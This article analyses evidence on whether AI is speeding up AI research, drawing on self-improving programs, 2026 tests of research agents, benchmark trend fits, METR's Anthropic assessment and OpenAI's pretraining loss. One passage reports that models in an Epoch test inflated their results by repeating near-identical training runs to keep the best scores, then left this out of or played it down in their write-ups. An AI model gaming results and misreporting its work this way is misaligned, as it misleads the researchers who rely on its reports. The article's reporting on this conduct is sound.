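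### What people kept fixed

The programs differ enormously in power, but in each one people had fixed something that the gains eventually ran up against:

| Program | What it could change | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AM | Mathematical concepts | Heuristics |
| EURISKO | Concepts and heuristics | The language for heuristics, part of the rating code |
| Architecture search | The layout of a network | Building blocks, search procedure, test |
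| Self-trained optimisers | The training rule | Size of the optimiser, practice problems |
| AlphaEvolve | Routines, schedules, circuits | Choice of problems and how to score them |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools and working methods | Language model, selection of agents, tests |

A program scored on a fixed test can only improve at what the test rewards, and a fixed language model limits the supply of ideas. For example, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search in which language models proposed changes to a training method and ran them. The search cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 within ten rounds, but the models' ideas mostly stopped improving early on. When the experimenters used the results to train the model that proposed the ideas, its average idea improved, but its best ideas didn't, because it had settled on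 simple changes that reliably worked.

That small model comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Because every record is public, the contest makes it easy to compare people and machines. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon, an optimiser that came out of mathematical research by people, cut the record time by 21% in one step. The paper contrasts such deep contributions with easier ones and counts four recent improvements made with the help of AI. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested 18 leading models on a version of the contest in 153 runs of up to eight days each. Agents beat the human baseline, but the company doubted that methods from the speedrun would necessarily work at larger scales.

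Even a long list of records broken by AI gives a forecaster little evidence about how much AI progress speeds up further AI research. The contest provides the goal and the starting code and evaluates every idea instantly, so it leaves out most of what makes research slow.

### Tests without a ready-made answer

Two groups tried in 2026 to test more of the work of AI research. Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

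GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure was only 15%. Even this improvement seemed to come from methods that Sol had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. This makes a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The models' help is less useful as a result, because a person has to check everything before building on it.

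Newer models, which had probably come across SDPO in training, did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Coming up with good ideas was therefore not the only obstacle, since the models also had trouble implementing one they probably already knew.

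*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the fixed test by using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives unfamiliar data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra processor time to answer each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

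They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with ideas much like those of the original authors, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, badly designed experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

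The agents did far better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and fixed all but one technical problem without help. Before the runs, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software showed nearly all the same weaknesses in judgement.

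The sample is only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Still, the rejections are hard to dispute, because the agents' built-in reviewer also rejected every draft. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. But because both papers were bad, their experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good work or just rejects everything.

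It is also unclear how much of the work at leading companies is this open-ended. If most progress comes from steady improvement on measurable goals, agents could automate much of it even if they still write bad papers. Anthropic gave agents a task with a measurable goal: finding training methods that reduce failures such as deception without making a model less capable. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

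These results will probably be out of date soon. Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse on their test. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research needs were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### How much the record should move the odds

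Someone who expects automated research to have little effect can point to half a century of programs that improved AI and then levelled off. People expected great things of several of them. If self-improvement tended to keep accelerating once it started, it might have done so in one of these programs by now, at least within the program's own narrow subject.

A program that automates a small part of research should have little effect on the pace of progress, whether full automation would later bring an explosion or a slowdown. With the values used earlier in the feedback equation, giving AI a 5% weight in research changes the steady pace of progress by only about 1% in either case. The overall trend during these decades is therefore almost no evidence about what comes after them.

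The closed loops are better evidence, because in each of them the gains could feed back into the search. EURISKO, the self-trained optimisers, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine make four. Take a forecaster who starts at 50% that automating most of AI research would cause an explosion. How far the four should lower that depends on how often a small loop would run away in a world where the big one eventually does (all these numbers are invented):

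| Chance that a small loop runs away if the big one would | Chance if the big one would not | Forecast after four that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 33% |
| 6% | 5% | 49% |

The lower row seems closer to the truth. These loops had a frozen model, a fixed test or a small space to search, any of which would stop a loop that might otherwise have kept going. The four loops also aren't independent. If they all stopped for the same reason, they count as closer to one failure than four, and the forecast in the upper row falls only to about 46%.

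The 2026 tests deserve more weight in near-term forecasts because they tried to cover whole research projects. An agent that can do the engineering but can't judge whether an idea is worth another week of work still needs a person for the slowest part of the research. This limitation makes a fully automated feedback loop less likely in the few months after the tests. It is much weaker evidence about later models, because developers are trying to train the missing skill.

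The frozen model is the most important limit to track, because companies have begun to remove it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes this as a feedback loop. The loop isn't closed yet, because Luna was weaker than Sol. If agents begin to train models that are better researchers than they are, and the gains still level off, the past record will look like a much better guide than it does now.

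## What benchmark indices show since 2024

If AI is already speeding up AI research noticeably, new models' scores should be rising faster than they used to. Two studies from 2026 found that they are. Epoch AI studied the whole industry and linked the faster rise to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR studied Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and dated the start of the faster rise to late 2025.

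### Eight curves for four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for a speedup in the ECI, in the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and in two indices that it built for the purpose. One of these combines several mathematics benchmarks. The other uses WeirdML, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure, with *t* as the time in years:

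| Curve | Equation | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | Constant for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Constant, or constant at two different rates |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
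| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *d*)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *b* exp(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*d* − *t*) | Becomes infinite at time *d* |

The lower rows are more extreme for the time horizon than they look, because the time horizon is already measured as a logarithm. If that logarithm grows exponentially, the number of doublings per year rises by a fixed percentage each year.

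Extra adjustable numbers improve a curve's fit to old data even when they only fit noise, so Epoch compared the curves by *cross-validation*, here a series of hindcasts. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to the scores of models released by June 2024 and compared their predictions with the scores of models from the next six months. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison, continuing to the end of the record. Epoch selected the curve with the smallest average error. It also tried windows of three, nine and twelve months, but had decided beforehand that the six-month window would be its main test.

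Developers now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch repeated the analysis with four versions of each dataset, including one that filled in a score for every day between record-setting models. Its main conclusions held in all four.

On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line. Separating reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions for these three. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning after the main training run and more computing power spent on each question.

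WeirdML showed no speedup, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This may be because developers haven't concentrated on training models for such a restricted setting. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so Epoch could easily have missed a real speedup.

The size and date of the speedup also depend on the measure. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while the time horizon began growing 40% faster that October.

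### Why the data fit several curves

Epoch couldn't determine the new growth rate precisely, because several other accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well. For example, suppose an index gains 8 points a year for two years and then 16 points a year for two more. The best-fitting quadratic curve stays within 1.5 points of this bent line throughout. If both are extended past the fourth year, they are 3.2 points apart after six months and 15.5 points apart after two years.

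A difference of 3.2 points is hard to see in a single ECI score. For example, Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The main test used a six-month window, over which a lasting change in slope and a steadily rising slope would produce similar scores.

Epoch measured this ambiguity by removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time for the daily data, and ranking the curves again. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 observations, beating it once would be enough. Epoch calls the technique approximate, and it doesn't give the probability that any particular curve is right.

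The cross-validation is also less demanding than a real forecast. June 2024 to April 2026 covers only three full, non-overlapping six-month windows, so one unusual period can decide the ranking. A forecaster in mid-2024 would also have had to guess that reasoning models needed their own trend line, whereas Epoch already knew that they mattered.

These problems make it hard to tell whether progress has settled at a new steady rate or is still accelerating. They cast less doubt on the finding that a single straight line fits worse than the alternatives, which held on three measures however Epoch prepared the data. But all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are not independent confirmations.

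### Anthropic's unreleased models

Researchers outside a company usually see only the models it releases, but METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks and training compute. METR took no payment for the assessment.

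The benchmark evidence came from the AECI. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts Anthropic's index at about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 until then:

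| Analysis | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of ordinary progress in one year. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. It allows for errors in the models' scores but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about the tasks (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

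The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing one of those assumptions, the distribution of task difficulty. Suppose each model solves every task below a certain difficulty, and three models released one year apart solve 50%, 90% and 99% of a benchmark. The second year's gain in capability is then 9% larger than the first year's if task difficulties follow the logistic distribution behind the ECI formula, but 18% smaller if they follow a normal distribution.

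The disagreement is greatest near the top of a benchmark, and METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. It also found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a rate of change means little unless equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of capability. Nobody has established that they do. The low end of METR's range, almost no speedup, is therefore hard to dismiss on the benchmark data alone.

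METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speedup. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

The baseline may matter as well. Commenting on METR's findings, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) separates the ECI trends of individual companies. The industry's speedup in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once and was fairly steady before and after. Anthropic then caught up and took the lead, so the pace of the industry's best score did not double twice. A comparison that starts in March 2024 therefore includes OpenAI's faster period in the industry's baseline, but no such period in Anthropic's. Anthropic's break also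 appears in the public ECI, so it doesn't depend entirely on the company's own index.

A forecaster who treats these breaks as ordinary noise will raise the estimate of volatility but miss the evidence that the drift can change. Suppose half the years on record had gains of 15 points and half had gains of 29, roughly Anthropic's old and new rates. The average is 22 and the standard deviation is 7. A further doubling, to 58 points, would be about five standard deviations above the average, so a bell curve with these values would give it almost no chance, even though half the years on record came after a doubling.

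### What METR could not publish

METR's overall judgement of about 2 also rests on evidence readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers.

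METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Brinsa reports that the METR team was not unanimous about the factor of 2. One figure became public in a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, where METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That agrees well with the AECI estimate, but outsiders can't tell whether the indicator was typical of the rest.

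### A jump as well as a steeper slope

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with the same pace before and after it, although the public scores alone would still allow one. The newest internal models had kept climbing above a line parallel to the old trend, and including them raised the estimate of the new pace from about 1.7 times the old one to about 1.9. The released models had looked more like a single jump than a new growth rate because those that followed Mythos gained only about three points in five months.

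This is METR's main public ground for rejecting a jump alone, but it doesn't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the pre-Mythos one also matched the scores quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when the steeper slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use the model.

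A straight line fitted to scores that include a one-off jump can overstate the underlying rate of improvement. Suppose Anthropic had been gaining 15 points a year and then sped up to 24.5, which is 1.63 times as fast. If a one-off jump of 2.7 points came halfway through a year of evenly spaced releases, a straight line through that year would have a slope of about 28.5, or 1.9 times the old pace. After another year, forecasts based on slopes of 24.5 and 28.5 would differ by only four points, about the uncertainty in a single AECI score.

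dprkay gave no formal comparison of the fits, and a line with an extra jump should match the same data at least as well as one without it. There is a reason to expect a jump, though, because Mythos models belong to a larger class than the Opus models before them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. dprkay first took this as an argument against a jump but then wondered whether it applied only to the change in slope. If Mythos Preview's training compute was on trend, the Opus models released around it may have been below trend, which would make the step between them look larger.

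The trend also depends on the model family. dprkay's line for recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that Opus was partly catching up by learning from Mythos outputs (distillation). If so, a forecaster who used only the Opus line would project a temporary gain into the future.

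dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would look like feedback acceleration from a distance. METR had only about a year of scores from after the break, well short of the 22 months needed to detect gentle feedback in the earlier example.

### Work that is hard to check

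Most of the evidence for a speedup comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Such tasks are convenient for measuring AI and for training it, because reinforcement learning needs a quick, reliable signal of success. The rate of progress could therefore double on these tasks while changing much less elsewhere. METR limited its estimate to "well-specified tasks" for this reason.

In late November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time-horizon measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Exponential growth in time horizon appears as a roughly straight line on the ECI's scale, so this alone does not indicate another speedup.

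The same update included two tests of judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness in current models, but a single round of tests can't show how fast the models are improving. A forecaster would need to repeat the tests on successive models, graded to the same standards.

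In September, the outside evaluator METR (2026) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the unreleased models in the Anthropic data. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on a strong result on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. This evidence from outside the index gives some support to the model's high AECI score, but it comes from the same kind of task that the index measures.

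*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the time horizons inferred from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the ECI implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures come to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

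Such a large gap is a good reason not to take the inferred horizons literally. It matters less for estimating pace, because a method that made every horizon 33 times too long would still give the right doubling time. Some of the gap may also come from requests that no model could have completed. If more than a fifth of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, no model can reach 80% success at any length.

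Naam's evidence on growth is more relevant. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and the comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the doubling. But if the gap keeps widening over several generations of models, the benchmark speedup will look limited to a narrow kind of work.

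### Scores that respond to the tests

Developers can also raise scores by training models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. This steepens a trend only if they do more of it over time, because a constant amount would raise all the scores without changing the slope. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks expanded during the same period as the breaks, so it may explain part of them. But much of this training probably also improved useful skills in programming and mathematics, and a benchmark index can't separate those improvements from gains specific to the benchmarks.

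dprkay raises a less familiar possibility, that these indices tend to form straight lines whatever is happening underneath. People write new benchmarks when models outgrow the old ones, and developers then train models to do well on the new benchmarks. If each round takes about a year and each new set of tests is about 15 points harder, scores will tend to rise by about 15 points a year. The slope would partly measure how quickly people write harder tests.

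This is only a hypothesis, and dprkay also suggests that large errors in the scores could be hiding an exponential curve or a single straight line. Researchers could test the hypothesis by fixing a large set of very hard tasks in advance and using only those for several years. If the tendency is real, the breaks in 2024 and 2025 are more impressive, because the scores bent in spite of it. The straight stretches on either side would be much weaker evidence of steady progress.

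## What pretraining loss shows

Benchmark trends depend on which tests people write and how hard developers train for them. Pretraining loss avoids much of this problem because it measures only how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Companies usually keep their loss figures secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic published some in late 2026. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026, although it isn't clear that AI contributed to the speedup.

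### Why developers track loss

A model can get a little closer to solving a benchmark problem and still score zero on it. Loss, or log-perplexity, is an average over all the *tokens*, the short pieces a model divides text into, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). It therefore responds to much smaller improvements, such as giving the correct next token a probability of 46% instead of 45%. Loss is also hard to saturate. Text is never fully predictable, so loss must have a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is.

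Loss is also closely tied to the process that produces the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

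But pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 16.6 points a year, so the gap is more than a year of progress.

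Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses a larger sample to estimate how much improvement is not reflected in loss. It covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on the ECI. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (35% to 75%) would have continued with no improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models.

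### OpenAI's thirteen models

On 22 November Pachocki published the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same code, which it had taken from its own codebase and held out of training. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased model with an even lower loss.

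Suppose a model starts with a loss of 0.80, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 45%. After a year, that probability would be 46% at the old pace and 53% at the new pace. The new line falls by 0.117 from mid-February to mid-November, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

The ratio depends on the fit. METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The ratio is high partly because the earlier period was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. METR's two lines imply that loss fell by an average of about 0.047 a year over the whole four years, and the pace since February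 is a little over three times that.

GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, is an exception to the flat stretch. Mowshowitz notes that its loss is similar to GPT-5.5's, so part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's newer models to a loss the company had already reached with a larger model.

### Two years of progress at once

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's circumstances explain most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so it had the computing power for much bigger runs once it solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared very close to METR's bend. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outsiders estimate that large training runs take three or four months, so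 OpenAI had time for another one between the two models.

On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace, but the results arrived late and all together. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out, but doesn't claim that it is definitely what happened.

Results from Magic, a company that trains coding models, allow a rough check of whether this could produce a large enough fall. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a tenfold increase in computing power cut loss on private code by 9%, from 0.222 to 0.202 bits per byte. Another tenfold increase cut it by only 4%, to 0.194. Loss measured in bits per byte doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

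If OpenAI's loss fell by 0.117 to about 0.70, it fell by 14%. That would take about 40 times as much effective compute at Magic's earlier rate, and several thousand times as much at its later one. If efficiency triples every year, two years of better methods would supply a factor of nine. Larger training runs would have to supply the rest, which is an easily believable factor of about five at the earlier rate but a hard-to-believe several hundred at the later one. Magic used different code and methods, so this shows only that gw's explanation is possible and that it depends on how quickly the returns to scale diminish.

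Faster research is the main competing explanation. AI could have helped OpenAI find better training methods sooner, or researchers could have had an unusually productive year without it. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. This slightly supports gw because it puts the burst after the break, but AI could have made smaller contributions earlier.

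The explanations differ most in what they predict for later models:

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Loss keeps falling fast, perhaps faster still |
| OpenAI resumed scaling after a delay | The fall slows once the spare computing power is in use |
| Several delayed ideas arrived together | The fall slows once those ideas are in use |
| The measurement is misleading | The break shrinks or disappears on other text, measured per byte |

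The unreleased model suggests that the fall hadn't ended by November. This doesn't settle much, because gw also expects several larger runs in succession.

### Whether the break is real

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible. He also asks whether OpenAI corrected for a change in its *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens.

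OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new one used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. A model with a loss of 0.80 would then score 0.84 without getting any worse. The old trend line fell by only about 0.07 in total, so an uncorrected change of that size could have hidden more than a third of the real progress. In that case, the old pace would have been about 0.035 a year, and the new pace would be 4.5 times as fast instead of seven. But the switch came long before February 2026, so it can't explain why loss began to fall faster then.

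Differences between tokenizers also prevent direct comparisons of loss between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. This lowers its loss per token even if its models are no better at predicting text.

A change in training data is harder to rule out. If OpenAI trained its recent models on more code, they would predict code better without necessarily improving at everything else. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing models on benchmarks instead of their loss on a fixed text. Its results suggest that changes in data are too large a part of progress to ignore. In its small training runs, better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training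 methods.

Ivanov's results make this explanation less likely. Models with low loss on code also tended to have low loss on web pages and other text, and the choice of text made little difference to the main estimate. Ivanov used only text from after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised it. But Ivanov's sample contains no OpenAI models, and OpenAI's test uses a small amount of code from a single company. Testing the same 13 models on several kinds of new text, with loss measured per byte, would be much better evidence.

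Later loss figures may be less reliable if companies start to use them as limits. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below certain loss levels until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that companies could game such a limit. For example, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains it, but could still be extremely capable.

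### Anthropic's curve and the capability indices

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so METR cautions against comparing the curves directly.

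This fits gw's explanation fairly well, since the company without a long flat stretch has the smaller break. But if Anthropic's loss really did speed up, OpenAI's two years of trouble can't be the whole reason for the faster progress in 2026. Both companies could have gained from new chips, better data or help from AI, and the loss curves alone aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, has a break at the same time as the one in OpenAI's loss. The break that METR found in Anthropic's AECI scores began several months earlier. If loss is related to intelligence, a sevenfold change in its pace should probably have some visible effect on capability scores.

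On 5 December Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason in a short research note. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Loss measures only the first ability, while the ECI and MCI let models use both. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

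Suppose an index rises by 16 points a year. At first, 14 of those points come from better reasoning and two from better prediction. Later the split reverses. The contribution from prediction has grown sevenfold, but the index still rises by 16 points a year.

One source of progress slowing just as the other sped up would be a surprising coincidence, unless OpenAI was moving researchers and computing power between them. METR presents the idea only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its full reports. Researchers could test it by having old and new models answer the same questions without working through them first. If the explanation is right, those scores should start rising faster in 2026, as the improvement in loss does.

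A forecaster estimating the chance of a doubling of overall progress shouldn't treat the sevenfold break as a sevenfold increase in the pace of AI progress. Loss may have fallen faster partly because OpenAI was getting more of its progress from pretraining and less from other sources.

### The odds a noise model would have given

At the start of 2026, a forecaster using a stationary noise model would have expected OpenAI's loss to keep falling by about 0.022 a year. Suppose the yearly volatility was also 0.022 (an invented figure). These are the chances the model would have given to a fall of at least 0.117 over the following nine months:

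| How the forecaster gets the drift and volatility | Chance of such a fall |
|---|---|
| Treats both as known exactly | 1 in 15 million |
| Estimates both from 13 quarterly changes | 1 in 4,000 |
| Estimates both from three yearly changes | 1 in 50 |

A forecaster who trusted the fitted values would have called the 2026 data nearly impossible. Accounting for the short record makes the data look much less improbable, but only because three changes are far too few to estimate volatility well. A longer record from the same slow period would have made the forecaster more confident and the forecast worse. Including GPT-4.5's unusually low loss would have improved the forecast by raising the estimated volatility. At twice the volatility, the chance in the top row rises to about 1 in 240.

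This supports the second forecaster's claim that past noise can't rule out a change in the process, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI feedback is the change to worry about. If gw is right, the drift changed because people fixed a problem with large training runs and used computing power they already had. Someone who knew about the failed runs and the spare chips could have expected a large fall in 2026 without assuming that AI would do any of the research.

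## Whether AI caused the acceleration

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and AI may be the cause if it is doing more of the research. Anthropic may also have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, given its researchers more computing power, or hired more of them. These causes can operate together, but the mix matters for the next few years because AI that speeds up research can keep getting better at it, while any gains from catching up with OpenAI would end once Anthropic had caught up.

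### METR's estimate

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute.

If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR said a total pace of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. With the same 80% share, progress at those paces would be about 1.2 or 2.1 times as fast as without AI.

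Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80%, so readers can't check it. The published interviews give different explanations. Brinsa describes one researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that dprkay could quote only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

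A single line fits the scores since October 2025 fairly well, which suggests the pace has stayed about the same. If other factors raised the pace at first and AI sustains it now, as in METR's account, those factors must also have faded about as quickly as AI's contribution grew. This is possible, because a one-off improvement raises the growth rate only temporarily. dprkay's guess that the pace reached 2 only recently requires less of a coincidence, but the scores are too noisy to tell which account is right.

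*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasises that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a lot if AI is the main cause of the acceleration. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### A late start on reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist proposes a cause that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The usual explanation is the extra reinforcement learning that came with reasoning models. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break, which looks so similar, should have a different cause. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training a year later.

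The leading models' public scores are not rising at four times the original rate, as they should be if reinforcement learning had doubled the pace everywhere in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, close to the 16.6 that Epoch estimates for the best models in general. A second doubling would have added about 16 points in those six months instead of seven.

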